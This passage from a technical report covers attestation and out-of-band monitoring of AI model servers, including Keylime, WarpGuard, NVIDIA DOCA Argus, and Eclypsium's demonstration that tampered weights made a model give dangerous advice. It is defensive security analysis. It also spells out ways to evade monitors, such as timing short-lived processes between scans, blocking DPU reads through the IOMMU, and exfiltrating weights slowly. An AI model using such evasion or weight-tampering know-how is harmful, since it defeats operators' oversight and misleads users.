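Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead below 11 per cent for common operations. Their figures are smaller than those in the last column because they divide the extra time by the longer total rather than the original time. The pattern is the same either way. Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the operation, so it takes up most of the time when the work on each record is light and nearly none of it in fine-tuning. A single prompt has a high overhead because the software first hashes 15 gigabytes of weights, which takes about 27 seconds. The session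 of 50 prompts needs that only once.

The researchers also used Tamarin, a program for finding flaws in security protocols, to confirm that the protocol meets their security goals. That result assumes that the CPU, the GPU and the link between them behave as designed, and it excludes side channels and physical attacks. The design does not yet cover training spread over several servers. Somebody also has to vouch for the reference values, such as the hash of the genuine test set. A signature on a score does not show that the test was a good one.

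### An hour after the check

The key broker decides whether to release the key when the VM asks for it. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the model server an hour later, they are inside the protected VM, where the weights are already decrypted in memory. The start-up evidence is still genuine and still matches the expected values.

Withdrawing the key once the workload is running achieves little. In NVIDIA's acceptance tests, a model whose owner has disabled its key fails to decrypt at the next start, but a copy that is already running no longer needs the key. Wisehart acknowledges this limit and leaves attacks after start-up to endpoint detection software, but attestation can only prove that this software was present when the machine started.

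An owner can extend the effect of an attestation verdict by using credentials that expire. If servers need a new network certificate every hour and the issuer requires fresh evidence each time, a server that fails the check loses its connections within the hour. This only works if the fresh evidence contains new information.

### Measuring files as the server opens them

Linux can supply new evidence through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a kernel component that continues measured boot after start-up. When a program opens a file that the policy covers, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register, normally PCR 10. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, a TPM quote over this register is in effect a signature over the log. A verifier can therefore replay the log and check it just as it would a start-up log.

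IMA's standard policy covers programs, shared libraries, kernel modules, firmware that the kernel loads, and every file that the root user opens for reading, according to the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy*. IMA hashes a file again if it has changed since it was last hashed. The Linux-IMA Wiki notes that IMA detects changes from a version counter, and that the administrator has to mount the disk with support for that counter.

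Under the rule about root, IMA hashes the entire weights file when a model server running as root opens it. At the speed of the PAL\*M prototype, hashing 500 gigabytes would take about 15 minutes. If the server runs as an ordinary user, which is better practice, the standard policy doesn't measure the weights at all. An operator who wants them in the log has to add a rule, and should time the hashing first.

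IMA also has a feature called appraisal, which blocks a file whose hash or signature is wrong. A server can use both measurement and appraisal, which differ in the same way as measured boot and secure boot.

### Keylime

Keylime is an open-source system that collects and reads this evidence. SUSE's *Remote attestation using Keylime* describes its parts: an agent on each monitored server, a registrar that enrols servers, a verifier, and a command-line tool for the administrator. Once the administrator has enrolled a server, the verifier repeatedly requests a quote, the IMA log and the start-up log from its agent. A newer version of the agent sends them without waiting for a request. The verifier compares every file in the log with an approved list. If a server fails, Keylime can send revocation messages to other machines and run scripts, for example to cancel the server's certificates.

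Red Hat's *Deploying Keylime for runtime monitoring* includes a sample failure. The verifier found 781 approved entries in a server's log and one unapproved entry, a script called bad-script.sh in the root user's folder. The failed quote arrived two seconds after the last good one. The verifier then marked the server as failed and stopped polling it, which ended monitoring when it was most needed. An operator who uses Keylime this way needs a script or a person to act on the first alarm.

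A single unlisted file makes a server fail attestation, so routine maintenance causes alarms unless the approved list is updated first. ManKier's *keylime_verifier* manual page lists a setting that ignores entries for files that changed between measurement and use. These entries may appear when an ordinary program writes to a file while another reads it. An attacker who swapped a file at the right moment would produce the same entries, so ignoring them can hide an attack.

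### Checks that events should trigger

Some events, such as a restart, require a new check regardless of the schedule. A restart resets the registers, so the old result no longer applies to the machine. In NVIDIA's architecture, a restarted pod has no key and must attest again to get one.

An update changes the attestation evidence. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists firmware, the host's kernel, the driver, the VM image and the model server among the parts whose updates require new reference values. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), the operator adds the new values before deployment begins, withdraws them if deployment fails, and removes the old ones once it has succeeded. If the new values replace the old ones at the start, every server not yet updated fails its next check.

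The operator should run the broadest check when the tenant changes, because wiping the disks does not remove malware from firmware. The operator should collect evidence from every device after the wipe and before the next tenant's data arrives.

### How often to ask

If a verifier checks a server every T minutes and an attacker makes a lasting change that the measurements cover, the next check comes T/2 minutes later on average and T minutes later at worst. The average assumes that the attacker's timing is independent of the verifier's.

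Shorter intervals mean more work. For N servers with k attesting parts each,

reports per second = N × k / (60 × T)

With 10,000 servers, 20 parts in each and a check every 10 minutes, the verifier handles 200,000 reports in 600 seconds, or about 333 a second. The last column shows how much an intruder could send out through a 10-gigabit connection during the average wait.

| Interval | Average wait | Reports per second | Data out at 10 gigabits per second |
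|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 56 | 2,250 GB |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 333 | 375 GB |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 3,333 | 37.5 GB |

Attestation adds little work for the servers. In the PAL\*M tests, producing the CPU and GPU evidence took about one second. The verifier has the heavier load, and that load is uneven. If a power cut restarts the whole site, all 200,000 reports are due at once, and a verifier sized for 333 a second needs 10 minutes to clear the queue. No server gets its keys while its report is in the queue.

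The table also shows that an intruder with a fast connection could copy 100 gigabytes of weights in 80 seconds, well within a 10-minute interval between checks. Restricting outgoing traffic would do more to prevent theft than checking at any practical interval. Repeated checks are better suited to finding an intruder who stays in the system.

### What repetition misses

Repeating an attestation request is useful only if the device takes a new measurement. If a device measures its firmware only at start-up, a verifier that polls it every minute receives 1,440 new signatures a day over the same measurement.

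Even IMA records only files. An intruder who overwrites part of a running program in memory, or feeds commands to an approved interpreter such as Python, may never open a file that the policy covers. Flipped bits in GPU memory can also alter a model's weights while the file on disk stays intact. Reading host memory from a DPU is one way to look for changes inside a running system.

An implant can also escape detection by leaving the flash before the next check. Suppose a device measures its flash whenever the verifier requests it, and an implant is present for 2 minutes of a 10-minute interval. One check at a random time in that interval has a 20 per cent chance of catching it. If checks run every 10 minutes on a fixed schedule, an attacker who knows the schedule can reduce that chance to zero. Random timing prevents this without requiring more checks.

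IMA does better here because PCR 10 is cumulative. If a malicious program runs for ten seconds and deletes itself, its entry stays in the log, and the attacker can't remove its measurement from the register. Restarting the server would clear both, but a TPM quote includes a restart count, so a verifier that stores the previous count will detect an unplanned restart.

### WarpGuard: following the program's path

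Control-flow attestation aims to detect attacks in memory by recording the path a program takes through its code. Before deployment, the owner maps which blocks of code may follow which. As the program runs, it leaves a trace, which a verifier checks for steps the map does not allow. An attacker who hijacks an approved program by overwriting an address in memory usually has to make it jump somewhere it normally would not.

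Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, extended this from CPUs to the combination of CPU and GPU in *WarpGuard* (2026). A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and tracing each one separately would overwhelm it. The GPU runs these threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose active threads all execute the same instruction. WarpGuard therefore writes one 16-byte record per warp, which cuts the volume of trace data by a factor of up to 32. If threads in a warp take different paths, each path gets its own record.

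It also records each time the CPU sends a program to the GPU, along with a hash of the program, the launch settings and the location in the CPU's code that sent it. A robot might have one approved model for detecting obstacles and another for a different task. If an attacker swapped them, the traces on both chips would look normal, and only the link between the code location and the program would reveal the swap.

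The researchers tested detection by reproducing a published attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices. An oversized input overwrote a function's return address in GPU memory, and the GPU jumped into a second function it should never have run. The second function belonged to the approved program, so a hash of the code would have matched. The verifier caught the jump because the map had no step from the end of the first function into the second.

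Tracing every block of code made the system between 15.5 and 120 times slower on eight image models. Tracing only the entry to each function reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times. On a set of scientific programs, the average slowdown was 39 times for blocks and 27 times for functions. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the tracing code. Dedicated tracing hardware on CPUs keeps the overhead below 5 per cent, but no public equivalent exists for NVIDIA's GPUs.

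WarpGuard is also a prototype, and several of its checks are incomplete. It collects CPU traces but does not verify them, and someone has to inspect the launch records by hand. It assumes that the operating system and the GPU driver are trustworthy. Its trace buffer is in GPU memory, where a hijacked program might erase the record of its actions before the CPU reads it. It identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast hash not designed to resist deliberate forgery, so an attacker might construct a malicious program with an approved hash. It also can't yet handle GPU code that software such as PyTorch generates while running, which rules out many large-model systems. For now it shows that the method can work on a GPU, but with overhead that few data centres would accept.

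### Stopping the system or letting it run

Refusing a key at start-up does little harm because nobody depends on the server yet. A failed check in the middle of a mission is harder to handle because people at a field site may be relying on the model. If they are, stopping it will certainly do harm, but letting it run may lead to stolen weights or false answers.

Let p be the probability that a failed check reflects a real compromise, C the harm from continuing on a compromised machine, and S the harm from stopping. Stopping is better when p × C exceeds S. If a compromise would do 20 times the harm of an outage, the system should stop once p exceeds 5 per cent.

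False alarms keep p low. The fleet in the earlier example produces 28.8 million reports a day. If a bug makes one in a million fail, that is about 29 false alarms a day. The Trusted Computing Group wants nearly all failures to reflect genuine problems, but concedes that this would require every device and connection to behave perfectly. Until then, the response should depend on what failed. One reasonable scheme follows.

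| Failure | Likely causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer in time | Network fault, busy server, or a host that withholds evidence | Retry until a fixed deadline, then treat as a mismatch |
| Reference values or revocation data out of date | The site's own maintenance | Keep running, release no new keys, renew the data |
| An older approved version | Unfinished update | Move the work to another server soon |
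| An unknown program or firmware | Unregistered update, or an attack | Cut outgoing connections, save the evidence, investigate |
| Bad signature or wrong chip | Hardware fault, or forgery | Stop |

Cutting outgoing connections prevents theft over the network while the model keeps answering local users, but it does not prevent false answers. If the answers control machinery, as in WarpGuard's robot, slowing or halting the machinery may be the safe choice. Systems that cannot stop safely need a second server that has already passed its checks.

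An attacker can shut the mission down under a strict policy by changing one measured file, or gain time under a lenient one by blocking the attestation evidence.

Somebody will also want to override the policy in an emergency. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the operator to restart, move or replace a pod, but not to obtain its keys. If a repair changes a measured component, the broker releases no production keys until somebody has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. This protects the weights but could leave a field site without its model for as long as the review takes.

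The broker is another weak point, because a pod that restarts while it is down gets no key. The first release of NVIDIA's architecture leaves it to the operator to arrange backup brokers. The mission's owner therefore needs to set up a second broker and a fallback release with approved measurements before anything fails. NVIDIA advises keeping the old measurements for such a rollback, while the Confidential Computing Consortium advises removing them after a successful update. An owner can reconcile the two by keeping one previous release on the approved list until the new one has proved stable, and removing it at once if it turns out to have a security flaw.

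## Monitoring from outside the host where no agent can be installed

Keylime can check only servers that run its monitoring agent, and some servers can't run it. In a classified enclave, officials may have accredited one exact software image, so adding a program could require a new review. An appliance may be a closed system on which the customer can't install anything. In a cloud, the tenant owns the operating system and may refuse the provider's software.

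Even where an operator can install a monitoring agent, an intruder with administrator rights can switch it off or feed it false information. *A Survey of Stealth Malware Attacks* (Rudd, Rozsa et al., 2016) compares rootkits, software that conceals an intruder, to a man-in-the-middle attack between parts of the operating system. For instance, when a program requests a list of files from Windows, a rootkit can intercept the call and remove its own files from the results. Rootkits also hide processes and network connections, so a monitoring agent on the same host may keep running without detecting the intrusion.

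Out-of-band monitoring collects its data through separate hardware. It can do this from three places.

| Vantage point | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Temperature, voltage, power use, hardware events, firmware versions | Processes, files and network connections |
| Network tap or DPU | Addresses, times and volumes of traffic | The process that sent the traffic, the contents if encrypted, and anything that stays inside the server |
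| Host memory, read by a DPU | Processes, libraries, open files and connections | Contents of GPU memory, processor registers, and programs that start and finish between scans |

### Readings from the BMC

*Out-of-band telemetry on Arm Neoverse based servers* (El-Haj-Mahmoud and Lewis, 2025) describes how sensor readings leave a server without passing through its operating system. Sensors on the main processor chip measure temperature, voltage and activity. A small control processor on the chip collects the readings, and a second one sends them to the BMC over a side channel. The BMC publishes them through Redfish, the same interface a verifier uses to fetch signed measurements. The design is a prototype that its developers ran on simulated hardware, but it uses published industry standards.

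Power readings can reveal unscheduled work. If the GPUs in a server that should be idle draw close to full power all night, somebody is probably using them. But an intruder who only copies a file of weights would barely change the readings.

The operating system can separately collect the same data as the baseboard management controller (BMC). If an operator compared the two copies, a lasting difference would suggest that software on the host had altered one. The comparison can't reveal a compromised BMC that reports false values for everything else it manages. A firmware version in a BMC's inventory is also weaker evidence than a signed measurement, because the BMC can report any version number.

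### Traffic at the network card

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable to a separate machine. A DPU can do the same job from inside the server, because traffic through its ports has to pass through its processors. It can also block that traffic. In a 2026 account of its security software, NVIDIA describes using the DPU as a firewall that tracks each connection by address and port. This works on encrypted traffic because addresses and ports stay readable.

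In the configuration that NVIDIA calls "Zero Trust", the DPU appears to the host as an ordinary network card, and the host has no access to its management functions. An intruder with full control of the host therefore can't simply log in to the DPU and delete its firewall rules.

Coverage depends on the cabling. The DGX B300 has eight ConnectX-8 cards as well as its DPU, and traffic that leaves through those cards bypasses the DPU's firewall. The BMC may also have its own network port. An operator has to tap the networks attached to the cards and the BMC port separately, or make sure they don't connect to anything outside the cluster.

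An intruder can also stay under a volume limit by copying data slowly. At one megabyte a second, copying 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 28 hours, and a busy model server might send that much in ordinary answers. A list of permitted destinations is harder to evade than a volume limit, and a site that serves a few known clients can write one.

### How Argus reads a running host

A network monitor can detect that a server contacted a strange address, but not which program did it. To identify the program, a DPU can read the host's memory. NVIDIA's product for this is DOCA Argus, which runs on BlueField DPUs. Its newest listed version, 1.5.0, dates from September 2026.

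NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* and *DOCA App Shield* together explain the process. The second is the manual for a library that reads host memory the same way Argus does.

1. Argus identifies the version of the Linux kernel on the host.
2. It loads a matching map of the kernel's data structures, which gives the position and size of each field. If it has no map for that kernel, it generates one, which makes the first start slower.
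3. It loads a second file that lists which physical addresses are ordinary memory. This keeps it from reading addresses that belong to devices.
4. It reads selected kernel structures by direct memory access. The kernel refers to them by virtual addresses, so the software first uses the kernel's own page tables to translate those into physical ones.
5. It decodes the bytes into processes, threads, open files, loaded libraries and network connections.
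6. A policy engine compares the result with its rules and with any approved list. It records a noteworthy activity as an event and a suspected threat as an alert.
7. Argus waits for an interval that the operator has set, and scans again.

The approved list contains SHA-256 hashes of permitted programs and libraries. An operator can keep one list for containers and another for everything else on the host.

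### A shell inside an inference container

Suppose a container is used only to answer requests with a language model. An intruder exploits a flaw in the model server to make it start bash, the usual Linux command shell, with its input and output connected to a remote computer. This is called a reverse shell because the victim's machine opens the connection. According to the guide, Argus could produce these messages during the attack.

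| What the intruder does | Argus message | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model server start bash | Process created | Event |
| Uses a copy of bash that was not in the container image | Foreign binary executed | High alert |
| Connects to an outside computer | Network connection created | Event |
| Sends bash its commands over that connection | Reverse shell detected | High alert |
| Types commands | Shell command executed | Event |
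| Erases the record of those commands | Shell history cleared | High alert |
| Sends out a large file | TCP connection excessive data | Low alert |

Each message can include the program's hash, its parent process, the container's name and image, and the outside address of the connection. An analyst can then see that a model server started a shell, which it should never do, and where the connection went.

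The attack might produce fewer messages. If the image already contains bash, Argus does not count it as a foreign binary. Argus can still raise an alert that a program ran in an unexpected way, but only if its profile records how that program should run. It can interpret only bash, so it would not list the commands of an intruder who used another shell. The reverse-shell alert would probably still appear, because it depends on where a process gets its input. An intruder who ran everything inside the existing Python process would start no shell, and the connection might be the only sign of the attack.

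The alert grades also need review. Argus gives its lowest grade to the table's last row, which matters most if the owner's main fear is stolen weights.

Argus reports but does not block. A related NVIDIA product, DOCA Vault, runs on the newer BlueField-4 and controls which processes can open which files, using Argus's findings about each process. It can do this because the DPU presents network storage to the host as a local drive, so every request passes through the DPU. DOCA Vault cannot control access to a file that the model server has already loaded into memory.

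### What the host has to allow

Argus needs a BlueField-3 or later in DPU mode, and each DPU monitors one server. The host must run Linux. For hosts that run virtual machines, NVIDIA has tested only hypervisors based on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The 2025 edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* allowed BlueField-2 but supported only x86 processors. The current edition drops BlueField-2 and adds 64-bit Arm.

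According to the App Shield manual, BlueField can follow page tables of up to four levels. Some recent processors use five, and on those hosts the administrator has to turn off the fifth level. The 2025 Argus guide repeated this instruction but the current one omits it, so an operator should test on the actual server whether this is still necessary.

The host also has to let the DPU read all of its memory, though the IOMMU normally limits which memory each device can reach. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, the administrator has to set the IOMMU to "passthrough", which lets the host's devices use physical addresses without that restriction. On a server without virtual machines, the administrator may turn the IOMMU off instead. Either setting also weakens protection against the server's other cards, and an intruder who took over the DPU would gain its access to the host's memory.

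Monitoring without an agent can still require changes to the host. NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025) states that Argus needs no configuration or action on the host, but its instructions include editing the host's boot settings and restarting it. If accreditation covers those settings, the change needs approval. GRUB records its commands in PCR 8, so the edit also changes that measurement, and the verifier needs a new reference value if its policy covers PCR 8.

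An intruder who controls the host's kernel might evade Argus without tampering with the DPU. The kernel programs the IOMMU, so the intruder might block the DPU's reads or redirect them to a clean copy of memory. NVIDIA writes that attackers can't tamper with security functions on the DPU because these are isolated from the host, but that isolation may not prevent this attack. This is an inference from how the IOMMU works, and no published test of Argus has settled whether the attack would succeed. At the least, an operator should treat a failed scan as an alarm.

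### Copilot and the problem of meaning

In 2004, Nick Petroni and colleagues at the University of Maryland presented an external monitor called Copilot. It was an add-in card with its own processor that read a PC's memory over the PCI bus. At regular intervals it hashed the kernel's code and compared the result with known good values. Copilot detected 12 real rootkits, each within 30 seconds of installation, and slowed the host by less than one per cent.

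Copilot could rely on hashes because kernel code should not change while the machine runs. NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* describes the same method for a single program. The DPU hashes the program's non-writable memory pages and rechecks them periodically. If an intruder overwrites the program's code in memory, the hash changes. IMA would miss this because it measures only the file on disk, which stays the same. NVIDIA lists support only for single-threaded programs, at beta quality, but model servers normally run many threads.

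However, most of what a defender wants to know is in data that changes constantly, such as the list of running processes. This data has no fixed hash, so the monitor has to interpret it, a difficulty researchers call the semantic gap. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer, 2025) explains that a program inside an operating system can ask for a process number, while an observer outside has only raw memory and must reconstruct the operating system's data structures from it.

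The map in step 2 has to be exact. Suppose a kernel keeps one record per process, with the address of the next record at byte 0, the process number at byte 8 and the name at byte 16. If the first record is at address 4,000, the monitor reads the process number at 4,008 and the name at 4,016, then follows the address at 4,000 to the next record. Now suppose a kernel update adds an eight-byte field at the start of each record. The monitor reads the address of the next record, which is now at 4,008, as the process number. It also follows the new field at 4,000 as an address, so it cannot reach the rest of the list.

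The App Shield manual notes that the map changes with every kernel update and when somebody installs a kernel module. An operator who patches the kernel without preparing a new map may leave the host unmonitored. If Argus can't generate the map itself, the administrator has to install debugging packages from the Linux distributor, which an isolated site has to bring in by controlled transfer.

Fellicious and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by training machine-learning classifiers to recognise structures in memory dumps, first from the remote-login program OpenSSH and then from whole virtual machines. Extra information about the memory's layout improved the results, and every method scored above 80 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed structures and false finds. Such classifiers could help an investigator decide where to look first, but at the lower end of that range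 they would make too many errors for a monitor that runs all day.

An intruder can also make the DPU misinterpret the host memory it reads. Malware that controls the kernel can remove itself from the process list and keep running. Argus has a high-severity alert for hidden processes, but NVIDIA doesn't explain how Argus finds them. A subtler attack uses the page tables. The processor keeps the address of the current tables in a register that a DPU can't read, so an intruder could point the processor to altered tables and leave the originals in place for the DPU to follow.

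### Memory that changes during the scan

A hypervisor can pause a virtual machine while it copies the memory. As Fellicious and colleagues point out, this guarantees that the addresses and the pages they refer to are consistent. A DPU cannot pause the host's processors, which keep changing memory during the scan.

In the example above, suppose the monitor reads the address of the next process record, and that process ends a microsecond later. The kernel reuses that memory for something else, and the monitor decodes whatever it finds there as a process. The monitor can guard against this by checking that the values are plausible, or by reading the list twice and keeping only the records that match. Both methods take time, and the second may discard a process that existed only briefly.

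Programs that run only briefly can escape between scans, as a short-lived implant can between attestation checks. Here the scan itself also takes time. Let s be the time a scan takes, w the wait before the next one, and d the lifetime of a malicious process. If the process starts at a random time, and each scan reads the process list at one moment,

chance of detection ≈ d / (s + w), up to a maximum of 1

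If each scan takes one second and there is a four-second wait between scans, a program that runs for 0.2 seconds has a 4 per cent chance of being seen. Cutting the wait to 0.2 seconds raises that to about 17 per cent. Removing the wait raises it only to 20 per cent, and any further improvement requires a faster scan. A network tap can record every packet instead of sampling, so a short program that sends data may appear only in the tap's record.

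Argus also limits how many processes, threads and open files it tracks, to avoid exhausting the DPU. An intruder could start thousands of harmless processes to reach the limit and then start a harmful one. Argus reports when it reaches a limit, and an operator should investigate that message even though NVIDIA grades it only as medium.

### The "1,000 times faster" claim

When NVIDIA launched Argus in 2025, it advertised detection "up to 1,000x faster than existing agentless solutions", which is a best-case figure. The 2026 account compares Argus with "software-only agentless approaches". Neither source identifies the competing product, the attack, the hardware or the scan interval, or cites a benchmark.

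NVIDIA compares Argus only with products that do not use a monitoring agent. Some of these examine copies of a server's disk at long intervals. If such a product ran once an hour, a system that detected the same change in 3.6 seconds would be 1,000 times faster, though NVIDIA may have calculated its figure differently. The figure does not show how Argus compares with a monitoring agent on the host, which can react as soon as a program starts.

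A better test is to start a known program in a container 100 times at random moments and record how often an alert appears and how long the alert takes to appear. The tester should repeat this with the server under full load and with programs that run for different lengths of time.

### The conflict with confidential VMs

Confidential VMs are designed to block the kind of access that Argus needs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that they are isolated from input and output devices as well as from the hypervisor. A DPU that reads memory by direct memory access is such a device, so Argus should be unable to find the processes inside a confidential VM, because the hardware would either refuse the read or return encrypted data.

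That conclusion is an inference, because NVIDIA's Argus guide doesn't mention confidential VMs. It does list Kata Containers as supported under certain settings, which a buyer could wrongly take to include confidential VMs. The host can read the memory of the virtual machine in which an ordinary Kata container runs, but not the memory of the confidential VMs that Kata starts in NVIDIA's architecture for protecting model weights.

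If the shell attack happened inside a confidential VM, Argus would probably miss everything in the table that depends on the container's own processes. It could still observe the host's kernel and the hypervisor process that runs the VM. A firewall on the DPU would still detect a new outgoing connection if the traffic passed through it, and the BMC would still report power use.

The owner has to decide which adversary matters more. A company that sends its model to a customer's data centre wants to keep the customer's administrators out, so it needs the confidential VM, even though the customer then can't inspect the VM. A site that owns both the servers and the model, and trusts its administrators, may gain more from reading memory.

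A company can build a monitoring program into the confidential VM's image before accreditation. Attestation can then confirm that the approved program was in the image when the VM started. This reintroduces a monitoring agent, which an intruder inside the VM might disable. The network and the BMC serve as independent checks, since the intruder can't alter either from within the VM.

### Baselines and false alarms

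Containers started from the same image should behave alike. NVIDIA relies on this to build a baseline profile of the programs, libraries, files and connections that a workload normally uses. Anything outside the profile is suspect. An operator can derive much of the profile from the image and fill in the rest by watching a test run. As with reference measurements, the server used for the test run has to be uncompromised.

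NVIDIA's deployment guide for Argus contains a counterexample to the company's launch claim that the product eliminated false positives. The guide's demonstration runs "sleep 100", a standard Linux command that only waits 100 seconds. The log includes one message about a foreign binary and two about foreign libraries, one of which was the standard C library that nearly every Linux program uses. The current guide grades both types of message as high-severity alerts. The demonstration ran outside a container and without an approved list, which probably explains the messages. The result also suggests how many alarms an operator could expect before writing such a list.

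False alarms add up here as they do in attestation, but a few programs may cause most of them. If 500 servers each start 2,000 processes a day, and one process in 10,000 causes a false alarm, staff receive 100 false alarms a day. If 95 of those come from one maintenance program, adding its hash to the approved list leaves five a day, which a small team can investigate.

A detector that looks only for known attacks raises fewer false alarms but can miss new ones. Rudd and colleagues make a related criticism, that many machine-learning detectors are built on the assumption that every input will belong to a category in their training data. A practical system looks for both known attacks and unfamiliar activity. It can treat a reverse shell as an emergency wherever it appears and queue an unfamiliar library for review.

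Baselines work poorly for AI agents that write and run their own code, because starting a shell may be normal for them and the programs they run may differ every hour. The operator has to rely more on limits that don't depend on predictable behaviour, such as which files and network addresses the agent may reach. NVIDIA's Sentry, announced in September 2026, monitors AI agents from a BlueField-4 DPU and can stop one that tries to leave its permitted software environment. However, it is part of a reference design and requires supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026).

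### Analysis on site

Monitoring data from a classified enclave usually can't go to a vendor's cloud service for analysis, and Argus doesn't require it to. Argus writes its events to files on the DPU in a standard text format and sends nothing elsewhere unless the operator supplies an address, which can be that of a server inside the enclave. The guide includes sample settings for two open-source programs that forward the data to a local search database.

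Copying the records promptly to a separate server also protects them. Argus starts a new log file when the current one reaches a set size, and it keeps only a set number of old files. By default it records one set of measurements per GPU every second, so a server with eight GPUs produces 691,200 records a day. If all messages share the same files, these routine readings could cause the record of an intrusion to be deleted sooner. The operator can reduce the volume by turning off event types that nobody uses.

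Some of the analysis depends on outside information. Argus reports the hash of each container image, but other software matches it to a known product, often using public catalogues. Lists of malicious addresses and programs also go out of date. An isolated site needs local copies of these catalogues and lists, and a schedule for updating them. The site's own baseline is less affected because staff can build and maintain it themselves.

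The records may be sensitive. Argus reports the commands that people type into bash, which can contain passwords, file names and project names. NVIDIA states that Argus extracts information only from kernel structures and so does not violate privacy, but bash keeps its command history in its own memory, so Argus appears to read more than kernel structures. A site should give the log server the same classification as the monitored hosts and let only a few people read the records.

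An absence of alerts may mean that the monitor has stopped. Argus sends messages when it starts, shuts down or fails, but a DPU that has lost power can't send one. The log server should therefore raise its own alarm when a host's regular GPU readings stop arriving.

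## When management controllers and DPUs are compromised

A DPU that can read a host's memory to look for intruders can often write to that memory too, and a BMC that can restart a stuck server can also restart it with weaker settings. An attacker who takes over either device gains the same powers. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed what an attacker could do to a running AI model with these powers.

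### The Eclypsium demonstration

Eclypsium partnered with NVIDIA to attack an NVIDIA computing platform, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). CNN reported the results in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), and Scripps News carried the story in full.

In one test, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights, and the model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, a model on tampered hardware produced advice for a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it. The story doesn't give the probabilities before and after the change, or how often the attack failed, so it shows that such tampering is possible but not how reliably it works.

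An attacker can alter a running model without changing its file on disk. The server may verify the file and load it correctly, but the weights then stay in memory that other devices can reach. Eclypsium calls the result an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the state that produces the answers (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

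*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes an example from Eclypsium's report in which a small change to the loaded weights makes a code-writing model more likely to weaken certificate checks or choose an unsafe library. Each such answer could pass for an ordinary mistake, whereas someone might question bad advice about chest pain. Reloading the weights from the verified file would undo the change, but an intruder who still controlled the DPU could make it again.

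Geller reports that the host is the easiest target, because its operating system and drivers already control the model. An intruder with full control of the host doesn't need the DPU, but the DPU gives an attacker a way in when the host has not been compromised, and security software on the host may not detect the intrusion.

### The conditions and NVIDIA's reply

The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches a DPU or a BMC. "Certain security configurations" also have to be off, though the CNN story doesn't name them. With access to the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. This takes some technical skill, which AI agents can partly supply. Eclypsium considers states such as China, Russia and the US capable of using the method against a chosen target.

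An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of", and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that such protections work only if operators configure and use them properly. Two independent experts reviewed the findings for CNN. Joe FitzPatrick said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct-memory-access attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology called the technique a general attack path on modern infrastructure. Eclypsium sells firmware security and gains from the publicity, but the experts' reviews and NVIDIA's part in the work make the findings credible.

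At CanSecWest in 2026, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael presented *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, which describes a way around UEFI Secure Boot on the BlueField-3 DPU. They used it to build the first known DPU bootkit, malware that runs before the DPU's operating system, and then reached the host's memory from the DPU.

The isolation that NVIDIA stresses protects the DPU from an intruder on the host, but not the host from an intruder on the DPU.

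### What the IOMMU can block

The main protection against a hostile device is the IOMMU. Suppose the operating system has given a DPU pages 100 to 199 of memory for network traffic. If the DPU tries to access page 350, the IOMMU blocks it, but in passthrough mode the same attempt succeeds.

DOCA Argus, the monitoring service that reads host memory from a DPU, needs the host's IOMMU to be in passthrough mode. NVIDIA's guide tells the administrator to add two boot options on the host, one to turn the IOMMU on and one to set it to passthrough. An audit that checks only whether the IOMMU is on will therefore pass a server whose DPU can reach all of its memory. The guide also requires the Argus container to run in privileged mode on the DPU so that it can read the whole system, which makes that container a valuable target.

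The CNN story mentions neither the IOMMU nor Argus, so it doesn't show that Eclypsium's demonstration relied on passthrough. We can infer only that the demonstration needed a DPU with access to the model's memory. A host prepared for Argus gives its DPU broad access to memory, but other protections might still have stopped the attack on such a host.

Argus only needs to read memory, whereas changing weights requires writing to it. An IOMMU can let a device read a page but not write to it, so read-only access could in principle let Argus keep monitoring the host while preventing the DPU from tampering with the weights. It would not prevent theft, because the DPU could still copy them. NVIDIA's guide doesn't describe a read-only mode, so a buyer who wants Argus has reason to ask for one. Until NVIDIA provides it, a site that uses Argus has to protect the DPU as carefully as the host's kernel.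 A site that doesn't use Argus should enforce the IOMMU's limits on the DPU.

An attacker can also use a GPU to compromise its host. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes how two independent research teams caused memory errors in two Ampere-generation NVIDIA cards and used them to gain full control of the host's memory. The attack worked only with the IOMMU disabled, which is the default BIOS setting, so a new server may lack this protection until someone enables the IOMMU.

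Even when enforced, the IOMMU on an AI server can't block transfers that the operator has configured it to allow, such as those between network cards and GPU memory. Where a PCIe switch sends data straight from a network card to a GPU, the transfer may never pass through the IOMMU. The operator therefore also has to check the switch settings and measure how much the stricter ones reduce speed.

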